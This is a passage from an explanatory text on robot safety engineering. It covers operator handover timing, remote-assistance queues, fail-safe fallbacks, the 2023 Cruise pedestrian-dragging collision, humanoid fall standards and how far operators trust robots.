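The quality of the correction and the time available have to be judged together. Suppose that the inspection robot has a 30 per cent chance of tipping over if nobody steps in. An operator who takes over in time reduces this to 5 per cent, while one who arrives late and turns sharply at the foot of the ramp raises it to 40. At full speed, where 35 per cent of handovers are in time, the overall chance is

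0.35 × 5% + 0.65 × 40% ≈ 28%,

which is hardly an improvement. At half speed, with 95 per cent in time, it falls to about 7 per cent. The same operator with the same skill is nearly useless in one case and very valuable in the other.

### Asking for help in order to learn

A robot may also call a person to learn from what the person does, and the best moment for that can be different. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm open a drawer and handle an object that lay at an unfamiliar angle. They let an expert take over at one of six fixed moments, recorded the rest of the task, and retrained copies of the same policy on the recordings, using the same number of expert actions for each copy. The retrained policy succeeded 42 per cent of the time when the expert had taken over at the start and 78 per cent when the expert had taken over at step 80.

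If an expert takes over too early, much of the recording shows things the robot can already do, such as opening the drawer. Waiting too long means the expert has to repair a mistake, and the recording lacks the start of the movement that the robot needed to see.

TimelyDAgger uses earlier calls to adjust when the robot calls the expert. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the call came too late, and the program lowers the threshold for the next call. If the robot would have done much the same as the expert, the call was unnecessary at that point, and the program raises the threshold. In 13 of 15 combinations of task and policy, the retrained robots did better than those trained with three other ways of collecting data.

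The expert in the simulations was a program that the researchers assumed could complete the task from any of the takeover positions. It needed no time to regain awareness, and a late call couldn't hurt anyone. If a real robot waited until step 80 at the ramp, its designers might learn a lot, but the robot could still tip over. Where injury is possible, the time budget has to set the latest moment for the call, and learning can only influence the choice of moment before that. The first signal would also be useful for safety, because if operators regularly begin by reversing the robot's last movement, its alerts come too late.

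### When many robots call at once

When one operator looks after several robots, the handover has a seventh stage, in which the robot waits for the operator to be free. Suppose each of four inspection robots needed help 11 per cent of the time, as the robots in the Recova session did, and independently of the others. When one robot called for help, there would be a 30 per cent chance that at least one of the others already needed the operator. Even a ten-second wait is too long for the ramp at either speed.

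Large fleets smooth out such coincidences because almost any agent can answer any request. In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at a time. The agents advise the cars and do not take control, but requests queue in the same way. Assuming each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 an hour, or nearly three per car if the requests were evenly spread.

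They are not evenly spread when many cars meet the same problem. If 1,500 cars ask at the same moment, the agents need

1,500 × 30 / 70 ≈ 643 seconds,

or about 11 minutes, to answer them all, and the average car waits more than five. The queue also refills if the cause persists. Suppose that every car needs an answer at each junction and drives for one minute between junctions. The agents can handle 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer only every 10.7 minutes and stands still for nearly ten of them.

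Something like this happened on a smaller scale in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights in much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up other traffic. The company said a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a human agent. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests and then a backlog, and the slow answers added to the congestion. If most of those crossings needed no help, the backlog came from a minority of precautionary requests that arrived together.

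Hiring more agents is an expensive solution. To clear 1,500 requests within a minute, Waymo would need 750 agents on duty, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. Waymo instead chose to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars information about power failures, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. One answer could also serve many cars that need the same information, such as whether the lights in a district are out, but a wrong answer would then reach all of them. Without the request figures that Waymo withheld from Senator Markey, outsiders cannot work out how close the fleet normally runs to its limit.

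### From Grade 1 to Grade 4

The robot's grade determines which stages of a handover fall to the operator.

| Grade | How the handover begins | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, estimating | The operator notices the risk figure | Everything, including noticing |
| 2, warning | The robot raises an alarm | Regain awareness, find a remedy, carry it out |
| 3, proposing | The robot sends an alarm with remedies | Regain awareness, judge the remedies, and drive only if none will do |
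| 4, selecting | The robot finds that it has no suitable recovery, or that its recovery has failed | Regain awareness, learn what the robot has tried, solve what it could not |

At Grade 1, the operator may already be too late when the handover begins. An operator who checks four screens in turn, for five seconds each, will take 5.6 seconds on average, and up to 15, to see a figure that has just jumped. A Grade 2 alarm removes most of that delay. At Grade 3, the operator often doesn't need to take the controls, because approving the corridor is enough.

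Handovers are rarer at Grade 4 because the robot handles the easy cases, such as ramps and blocked corridors, by itself. The operator therefore gets little practice and sees mainly the failures the robot could not resolve. The scene may also have changed since the operator last looked, for example because the robot has folded its arm, backed up or moved a box. The handover message has to include what the robot tried and what happened, or the operator may start by trying the same thing again. However, a Grade 4 robot can often reach a safe state before it calls the operator, who then has minutes instead of seconds to respond.

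## When stopping is not safe and when recovery fails

A Grade 4 robot that runs out of recoveries can stop and wait for its operator, as long as stopping is safe. The rule "when in doubt, stop" suits the inspection robot on a level floor, where it can stand for hours without hurting anyone, but a robot that stops on a stair or in traffic can be a danger itself.

### Where stopping does harm

A *fail-safe* machine goes into a safe state when a part fails, without relying on that part. For example, many robot arms have brakes that a spring closes and electricity holds open, so a power cut locks the joints. A *fail-operational* machine keeps working after a fault, at least until it reaches a safe state, and usually needs backup parts such as a second computer or battery. In *degraded operation*, a machine keeps working with reduced abilities, for example at half speed or without a load.

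Fail-safe design is usually cheaper because it needs fewer spares, but it requires a safe state that the machine can hold after the fault. In some situations, simply stopping doesn't provide one.

| Situation | What can happen if the robot just stops | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| A balancing humanoid loses power | It falls over | Sit or kneel while some power remains |
| A tracked robot is on a stair above a person | The brakes lock the tracks, but the whole robot slides | Hold still, ask the person to move away, then drive to the nearest landing |
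| A car develops a fault in a live traffic lane | Another vehicle hits it | Pull over, if nobody is close to the car or under it |
| A car is in front of a fire engine | The firefighters arrive late | Move aside, with remote help if necessary |
| An arm is holding a hot load | A gripper that needs power to stay closed drops it | Put the load down in a prepared place, and use a gripper that stays closed without power |

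Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned, had these problems in traffic. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) closed an investigation, opened in December 2022, into Cruise cars that could brake too hard or become immobilised. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that the cars had also interfered with emergency crews and held up traffic.

Factory robots have a similar problem when they lose permission to continue halfway through an action. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define approved ways out of each action, then test them by withdrawing the robot's authorization at random moments and comparing its behavior with the plan. For the arm with the hot load, such a test would include the moment when the load is above somebody's workplace.

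### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. The most detailed account is Cruise's (2024) filing with a California regulator, which contains an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise hired Exponent, and Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, which makes their admissions more credible.

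The times below count from the moment when the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

1. At −2.9 seconds, a human driver in a Nissan hit the pedestrian, who had crossed against the signal and paused in the lane next to the Cruise car's.
2. At −0.78 seconds, she landed in front of the Cruise car. Braking at that instant would just have avoided contact, but the car sent its first braking command half a second later.
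3. At 0 seconds, the car hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel then ran over her.
4. At 1.78 seconds, the car came to a stop.
5. At 1.83 seconds, it moved off again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath.
6. Within 5 seconds, remote staff connected to the car, which was still moving.
7. At 5.8 seconds, the car entered a degraded state because its left rear wheel had not turned as far as the others.
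8. At 8.8 seconds, it stopped for good. It had dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

She survived with severe injuries. Without the degraded state, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's software misjudged the location of the impact. It chose its response according to what the car had hit, where and how hard. A frontal collision with a person would have triggered an emergency stop, after which the car stays put. The software instead registered a side collision, which it ranked as less severe, and responded by pulling over.

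Exponent traced the error to the car's lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light. Just before the impact, they could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software located her beside the car. Failure to recognise her as a person did not affect the choice of response, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person.

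A map error made the movement possible. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over would have ended, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed, so a routine health check would not have prevented the dragging.

### Why pulling over made things worse

Pulling over protects against further collisions with traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is in the way. Suppose staying in the lane carries an expected harm of 1 unit, and driving off with a person under the car causes 100. Moving is then better only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 per cent. If a car has just hit something it must treat as a person, it cannot put the chance that low unless its sensors have located the person. Koopman also concludes that a car should not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including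 anyone under it.

The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. The remote staff would have needed some seconds to understand the scene, like anyone taking over from a machine, but the car would only have blocked a lane while it waited. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly.

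A pull-over is meant to end in a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that this term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if another option would leave less risk. Here, the better option was to do nothing.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the updated software would have kept the car stationary in this collision. The recall covered 950 systems. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision by then was about 39 per cent if the true rate was one in 10 million miles, and about 5 per cent if it was one in 100 million. The collision therefore fits the more frequent end of the range better, though a single event is not enough to establish the rate.

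### Robots that fall when the power goes

A two-legged robot uses its motors to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts their power can bring it down. Some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kg). Mint quotes Michele Silva, of a functional safety firm, warning that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". The makers told the newspaper that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed someone.

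Existing standards leave a gap here. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that must balance actively. The standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not address industrial sites.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard to fill the gap, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It was a committee draft in June 2026. It applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels they have. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the industry had found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is. More than 120 experts from 17 countries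 are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028.

Even then it will cover only workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access. It excludes homes and does not deal with the hazards of loads such as molten metal. It would not cover a humanoid that serves in a restaurant, or the spill when a balancing robot drops a ladle in a foundry.

Mint describes what manufacturers are doing in the meantime. Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. Dexmate puts its robot on a wheeled base and keeps the battery low down, so the robot doesn't need to balance. Neura Robotics makes a two-legged model that weighs 176 pounds (80 kg). If a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to regain its balance, and if that fails, it collapses onto itself.

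A controlled collapse reduces the area in danger. A 1.7 m tall robot that falls rigidly can hit anything within 1.7 m of its feet, an area of about 9 m². If it folds up within half a metre, the area is 0.8 m². But someone standing right beside it could still get hurt, and the joints have to fold as intended even when one has failed or the battery has died. The description of the collapse comes from Neura's founder, who gave the newspaper no test results.

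### What to try next

Neura's robot has two fallbacks in a fixed order. Cruise's cars had a longer list of fallbacks for technical faults, and Exponent reproduces that list from a company safety report.

| Degraded state | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under tighter limits, then returns for repair |
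| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Switches to the secondary system and slows gradually, steering clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

As the car loses abilities, it has to accept a worse place to stop, and each fallback needs fewer working parts than the one before. Relying on fewer parts each time is a good rule for any robot, because whatever made the first recovery fail may also affect others that depend on the same parts. If the inspection robot gets stuck on the ramp, it could first try to back down. If its tracks slip, it could lower its arm and hold its position. If its computer fails, spring-loaded brakes could lock the tracks.

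Cruise's list ranks faults in the car, but on 2 October the car was working normally and had a wrong picture of its surroundings. It used the list only when the wheel readings diverged. Exponent says the degraded state caused an immediate stop. Koopman objects that this mode slows the car gradually, which fits the three seconds the car took to stop. Braking at 4 m/s² from the car's top speed during the pull-over would have taken less than one second. A recovery therefore needs its own emergency stop for when something unexpected resists the movement.

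Repeating a failed recovery makes less sense each time, because every failure is evidence that the robot has misdiagnosed the problem. Suppose its diagnosis has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and the recovery works 60 per cent of the time if the diagnosis is right but never if it is wrong. The first attempt has a 48 per cent chance of success. If every earlier attempt has failed, the chance is 37 per cent on the second, 23 per cent on the third and 12 per cent on the fourth.

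If success saves an inspection worth 5 units, the third attempt is worth about 1.2 units and the fourth about 0.6. An attempt with a 1 per cent chance of an accident that loses 100 units has an expected loss of 1 unit, so the robot should give up after three attempts. It should count attempts over the whole incident, because a robot that restarts the count whenever it changes method could alternate between two methods that don't work until its battery runs out.

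### What the operator has to know

After the Cruise collision, information about the failed recovery reached staff slowly and incompletely. Three minutes after the impact, the car sent remote staff a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the pull-over. According to notes from a later interview, one remote worker had seen the car "already pulling over to the side". Yet the first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the collision. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had called the emergency services, and a bystander called them.

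A robot should report a recovery as a separate event and keep recording until it has come to rest. The report should include the estimate behind the choice of recovery, what the robot tried and what happened. It should also say how long the robot can hold its present position, because an operator with four robots will treat one whose brakes hold without power differently from one with ten minutes of battery left. If anyone may be hurt, the report should say so first, with an instruction to call for help and a warning not to move the robot.

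### When the monitor has the same blind spot

A monitor can catch a controller's mistakes only if it does not make the same ones. If the inspection robot's tilt sensor sticks at 5 degrees, the controller will drive the robot up the steep ramp, and a monitor that reads the same sensor will report a gentle slope.

Suppose the controller and the monitor each fail on one ramp in 1,000. If their failures are independent, they fail together on one ramp in a million. If a tenth of the failures come from a sensor they share, they fail together on about one in 10,000, a hundred times as often. A second copy of the software on a second computer would not help, because it would receive the same wrong reading.

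Cruise's collision detector had a weakness of this kind. It worked out where an impact had occurred from the car's existing record of nearby objects, which depended on lidars that could barely detect the pedestrian. The lidars were working, but their blind spot had the same effect as a shared fault. The dragging ended because the car detected a mismatch between wheel-speed readings, which do not depend on a view of the road. The mismatch showed that the car was not moving as it should, though not that a person was under it.

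The inspection robot could use a similar check. Climbing takes more motor current than driving on level ground, so a high current with a tilt reading of 5 degrees suggests that something is wrong. The robot may not be able to tell whether the tilt sensor has failed or a track has jammed, but in either case it should stop climbing.

### Planning for the failure

All these fallbacks start after something has gone wrong, and some failures leave no time for them. A gripper that suddenly loses its hold on a bottle of hot water cannot catch it again. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) therefore have the robot assume a failure will happen and plan its movements so that the failure does little harm.

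The planner looks for the path with the lowest total of

movement cost + w × Σ P(contact | failure) × S,

added up over every step of the path. P is the probability that a failure at that step leads to a harmful contact between part of the robot and something nearby, and S is the severity of that contact. The sum includes the robot's body, the object it carries and anything inside that object. The weight w sets how much harm counts against efficiency.

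For example, suppose the inspection robot carries a tool along a gantry. If it drops the tool on the left, there is a 4 per cent chance of hitting a person (severity 100) and a 50 per cent chance of hitting a pipe (severity 2), so the expected severity is 5. On the right, the chances are 0.5 per cent for a person and 90 per cent for a pipe, so the expected severity is 2.3. The robot should keep right, although a dropped tool is more likely to hit something there. A no-go zone around every object could block both sides.

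Nguyen and colleagues also built FailBench, a simulator that can disable a robot's motors, sensors or gripper during a task, but their experiment tested only dropped objects. A simulated Franka arm carried a block over a table along one of four paths, past objects with a severity of 10 or 2. The program estimated P from how much the outlines of the block and each object overlapped when viewed from above. Each path had 60 runs, with a 25 per cent chance of a drop in each, so about 15 drops per path.

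| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total cost | Average harm in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The prediction correctly identified the safest path and the most harmful one. It ranked path 1 slightly ahead of path 3, but path 1 did eight times as much harm. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric estimate is too simple for realistic predictions because, for instance, it does not account for bouncing or rolling. With so few drops, some of the difference may also be chance.

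With w = 1, path 2 had the lowest total cost but did the most harm in the simulation. Any weight between about 1.2 and 4.7 would have selected path 3, which requires 6 per cent more movement and did a fourteenth of the harm. The method can therefore favour a dangerous path if the designer sets the weight too low, and the formula does not determine the right value.

The formula also requires identifying every nearby object and estimating how badly contact would damage it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could do this from images. The formula assumes that a failure happens, so it does not account for how likely one is. A robot choosing between a smooth floor and a slippery gantry would have to multiply the harm on each by the probability of failing there.

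### A fallback for each grade

At Grade 1, recovery typically fails because nobody looks at the risk figure or because the figure is wrong. The fallback therefore has to work even when nobody is watching and the figure is wrong. On the inspection robot, for example, a switch cuts the motors at a tilt of 35 degrees, and the brakes lock when they lose power.

A Grade 2 robot needs the same independent switch as at Grade 1 in case it misses a danger. If it sounds an alarm and nobody answers, it needs to start a fixed response, such as slowing down and then stopping on level ground, before the time budget runs out.

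At Grade 3, a hurried operator may approve a bad proposal, or a good one may go out of date before the robot acts. The robot must therefore check the conditions again before it moves and be able to abandon the action partway. For every stage of the action, it needs a position it can reach and hold, which on a stair may mean finishing the climb to the landing.

The typical failure at Grade 4 is that the robot chooses a recovery that fits its estimate of the situation but not the real situation, as in San Francisco. Before the robot moves, a sensor not used in the estimate should confirm that the way is clear, and such a sensor should be able to stop the movement at any point. If the check fails after a possible contact with a person, the robot should stay still and call its operator, even if it is blocking the road.

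## How far operators trust the robot

Every fallback that needs a person depends on how much that person trusts the robot. An operator who trusts it too much may approve a bad detour without looking at the picture. One who trusts it too little may ignore a correct alarm, or take control from a robot that was about to stop safely by itself.

### Trust and reliance

Trust and reliance are different. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that a machine or another person will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the robot drive on while looking at another screen. People tend to rely on machines they trust, but an operator may trust an automatic function and have no time to switch it on. An operator of four inspection robots may also distrust one of them and rely on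 it anyway because another is stuck.

Operators can rely on a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See use the established terms *misuse* for the first error and *disuse* for the second. More trust would have helped in the mills, but on the ship it would have made no difference or done harm. The aim is therefore calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do.

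An operator's trust can match the robot's average ability and still not help the operator decide when to rely on it. Suppose the inspection robot climbs 99 per cent of dry ramps safely and 60 per cent of wet ones, half of the ramps are wet, and the operator expects about 80 per cent on all of them. In Lee and See's terms, this operator's trust has poor *resolution*, because it hardly changes when the robot's ability changes a lot. Trust also needs *specificity*, meaning that it attaches to a particular function. The operator may have good reason to trust the robot to find its charger but not to judge ramps.

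### Following a robot that got lost

Robinette, Li and colleagues tested misuse with a staged fire in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, and did not tell them the purpose of the study. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

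While the volunteer was reading in the closed room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The robot, now brightly lit, pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through. Every volunteer followed it, even if it had performed badly before. Volunteers questioned its directions only when it also made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

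These results are weaker evidence of overtrust than they seem. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. The back exit was also a real exit. A robot that has trouble finding a conference room may still be able to find the way out, although the volunteers had little reason to prefer its route to the one they knew.

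Simulations had led the researchers to expect the opposite. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) describes a navigation task in which people lost a significant amount of trust after a single failure. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may make people more willing to follow a robot, partly because they can shift responsibility to it, but nobody has confirmed that explanation.

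*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports how many participants followed a robot in a later virtual experiment that simulated an emergency. Either one robot led the person all the way to the exit, or several robots stood along the route and each pointed to the next.

| Before and during the emergency | Followed a robot that led them | Followed robots that pointed the way |
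|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd running the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

People made both errors with the same robot. Most followed it after it had made a mistake, and a quarter ignored it when it had made none. A crowd running the other way stopped more people from following the robot than its own mistake did, so people may rely more on what they can see than on what they remember about the robot. This is another reason for the inspection robot to send a camera image with each alarm or proposal.

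Wagner warns against relying on simulations alone, because his laboratory had mixed success confirming earlier simulated results with physical robots. He also found that people's movements often conflicted with what they said they had done.

### When a robot fails, and how

How operators respond to a failure depends partly on when it happens. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people drive a robot through difficult runs in which its automatic mode became unreliable for a while, at different points. These drops changed how much people trusted the robot, and when and how often they switched between automatic and manual control. People behaved differently after an early drop than after one in the middle or near the end. Their trust also depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance, which is a poor basis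 for calibrating trust.

The follow-up, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), measured trust during the run. This timing is better for studying whether an operator will step in, because a questionnaire at the end can miss trust that the operator lost early and later regained.

Some kinds of failure reduce trust in a robot more than others, and these are not necessarily the dangerous ones. In an online study, *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their pay on either the arm or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A score of 5 means full confidence in betting on the arm, and −5 means full confidence in betting on the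 coin. The table gives the average change in score after the first video.

| What the arm did first | If the video ended there | If the arm then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Threw a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Threw a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
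| Succeeded at once | – | +1.31 |

Viewers lost the most trust in the arm when it fumbled or froze, and the least when it smoothly did the wrong thing. In the videos with the flask, 42 per cent of viewers thought the arm had succeeded, although the bottle was still on the table. The evidence that trust differed between the five failures is weak, because the difference fell just short of significance once Violette and colleagues corrected for multiple tests.

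If the pattern holds for larger robots, operators would be slower to lose trust in an inspection robot that drives smoothly up the wrong ramp than in one that freezes at the foot of a ramp. That is bad for safety, because the first robot may fall off the ramp, while the second is only a nuisance.

### Winning trust back

Trust came back quickly in the same experiment, without any apology or explanation. After two further videos in which the arm succeeded, 95 per cent of participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3. People whose first video had shown only a failure remained slightly less confident, averaging 3.88 against 4.58 for the others.

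Some of this is reasonable. Someone who starts with no idea of the arm's success rate, and regards every rate as equally likely, should expect a rate of 60 per cent after one failure and two successes, and 80 per cent after three successes. Both are better than even odds. But 60 per cent is far too low for a ramp above a walkway, and two trips without trouble after a near-fall are poor evidence that the robot has improved. Single failures are also the easy case. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, point out that researchers have studied single failures widely, whereas robots at work can fail repeatedly.

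*When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) describes earlier findings that a robot can also repair trust after a mistake by apologizing or promising to do better, if the timing is right. Attempts made straight after the mistake did not work. It did help to tell people, as they were deciding whether to follow the robot, that its route was faster than the marked exits.

An apology can restore an operator's trust without making the robot any better at finding the way. If the robot is still faulty, that makes the operator's trust less well calibrated. A message after a failed recovery should therefore state what has changed. Unlike "Sorry, I will be more careful", a message such as "Tilt sensor replaced and tested on two ramps" gives the operator a reason to rely on the robot again.

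Explanations can have a similar effect before anything has gone wrong. In an experiment by Kox, van den Boogaard and Turjaka (2024), a robot did something people did not expect. Their trust fell when the robot was not very transparent and stayed stable when it was more transparent. The outcome affected trust equally in both conditions, so the explanation did not stop people from judging the robot by its results. That is reassuring where results come quickly and do no harm, but a result such as a fall from a gantry comes too late to correct anyone's trust.

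Not every study finds that trust falls after a robot fails. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025), about 40 people worked with different versions of a robot. Regardless of the version, their trust fell after a series of trials without errors and rose after the robot had failed. The first ratings may have reflected high expectations and the later ones growing familiarity, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

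Operators can also think well of a robot that behaves unsafely. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 people assemble a toy radio with two versions of a robot arm. One version bumped their hands more often, an average of 0.5 times compared with 0.06, but it was faster and needed fewer restarts. Eleven of the 16 preferred it, and questionnaires on workload, usability and teamwork found no significant difference between the two versions. A company therefore has to count bumps to find out whether a robot is safe to work beside.

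### Reports on the robot's own competence

If people judge robots so unevenly, the robot could state how well it expects to do. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested this in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, before they developed their method for reassessing competence during a task. They had 155 people guide a simulated robot across a grid, where craters ended the mission and debris threw the robot off course. Participants could let the robot drive, drive it themselves or abort the mission.

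In one set of tasks the robot gave no report. In another it rated its confidence in reaching the goal before it started, as "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good". For some participants the rating came from 100 simulated runs of the task, and for others the program picked it at random. Some participants also had a robot that followed its plan, while others had one that moved at random half of the time.

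Each task began with 5 bonus points. The operator lost all 5 if the task failed, 3 for aborting it and 0.1 for each step of manual driving. Aborting was therefore better than leaving the robot alone only if the robot was more than 60 per cent likely to fail. The deduction for manual driving resembles the situation of an operator with several robots, where driving one takes time away from watching the others.

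The informed reports led to significantly fewer failures than no reports. The effect was moderate, and smaller than the effect of a robot that drove well. People took over more often when the robot reported low confidence and left it alone more often when it reported high confidence. They also aborted more missions when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been missions they called off, which is good for risk but not for the task.

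Self-rated trust was slightly higher with informed reports than without them, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.06 for the robot's capability and 0.25 for its reliability), even though the paper's abstract reports small increases. An honest report should raise trust before an easy task and lower it before a hard one, so average trust could stay the same even if the reports work as intended. The statistical tests also treated every task as a separate observation, although each participant did about eight tasks, which makes the significant results look more certain than they are.

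The most important finding for a designer is that people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. They had only a few tasks to notice that a report was worthless, and nobody had told them it might be. An operator with months of experience might do better.

### When showing uncertainty helps

Many designers hope that displaying a robot's uncertainty will calibrate operators' trust in it. A calculation shows how much this depends on the quality of the display. Suppose half of the inspection robot's routes are easy and half are hard. The robot has a 5 per cent chance of an accident on an easy route and 40 per cent on a hard one, while an operator driving by hand has a 15 per cent chance on either. The operator hands the robot every route it reports as easy and drives the rest.

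| How the operator decides who drives | Accidents on easy routes | Accidents on hard routes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot always drives | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |
| Operator always drives | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Accurate report | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Overconfident report, which calls half of the hard routes easy | 5% | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| Random report | 10% | 27.5% | 18.8% |

Operators do best with the accurate report. An operator given the overconfident one would do better to ignore it and drive every route by hand, but may not have time to. A robot's risk estimate therefore has to be calibrated before it can help operators trust the robot the right amount, and few of the estimates that robots compute today are calibrated.

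The operator also has to be able to use the report, and the earlier signal detection experiment suggests that people make poor use of an aid's stated certainty. A five-word scale, with ratings such as "good" and "bad", is easier to act on than a percentage, but if a 2 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of a fall both count as "good", the operator can't tell them apart.

The last condition is that the report arrives in time to act on, which can conflict with accuracy. An operator has plenty of time to study a report made before the robot sets off, but it may be out of date by the time the robot reaches the ramp. A report made at the foot of the ramp is up to date but leaves only a few seconds to read it. If the report arrives too late, the robot drives every route and accidents return to 22.5 per cent, however accurate the report was. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020)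 describes a robot that can discuss its chances before, during and after a mission, which would at least keep the operator informed throughout. The team demonstrated it on a small humanoid but did not test its effect on trust.

### How trust goes wrong at each grade

At Grade 1, operators are likely to go wrong by misreading the risk figure. A 2 per cent chance of tipping sounds small, but if it applies to each crossing, the robot is likely to fall eventually. An operator may also mistake the chance of failing the task for the chance of injury. Apart from the signal detection experiment, the case that operators misread the figure rests mostly on inference. Designers can reduce the risk of misreading by stating what the figure covers, for example "2 in 100 crossings like this one end in a fall".

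People working with a Grade 2 robot come to treat its silence as a sign of safety, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight experiment directly supports this. Trusting silence can be sensible within the conditions for which engineers set the alarm. In the earlier example, only about 1 silent minute in 20,000 was dangerous. Outside those conditions, silence gives no such assurance, and operators can't hear the difference. An alarm that has lost a sensor should therefore show that it is no longer monitoring for danger.

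Proposals at Grade 3 invite approval, and experiments show that people accept wrong recommendations, sometimes without needing a reason. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which people collected bricks of different values. On the first move they could see a brick of the highest possible value, but a humanoid robot pointed to one they could not see. In about 30 per cent of cases they chose the hidden brick. It was worth just as much, and they may have wanted to be kind to the robot. Fluent reasons from a language model may make people approve even more readily. This is an inference from such results and from the effect of transparency on trust, but it is plausible because a well-written reason for taking the corridor reads the same whether or not there is a pallet in it.

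Grade 4 makes it hard for operators to learn how far to trust the robot. Suppose that it chooses a wrong recovery 1 time in 200 and that an operator sees ten recoveries a shift. After 20 shifts, 37 per cent of such operators will have seen no wrong recovery. Operators will therefore form different opinions of the same robot from their own experience, so they also need to know the failure rate for the whole fleet.

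### Losing practice

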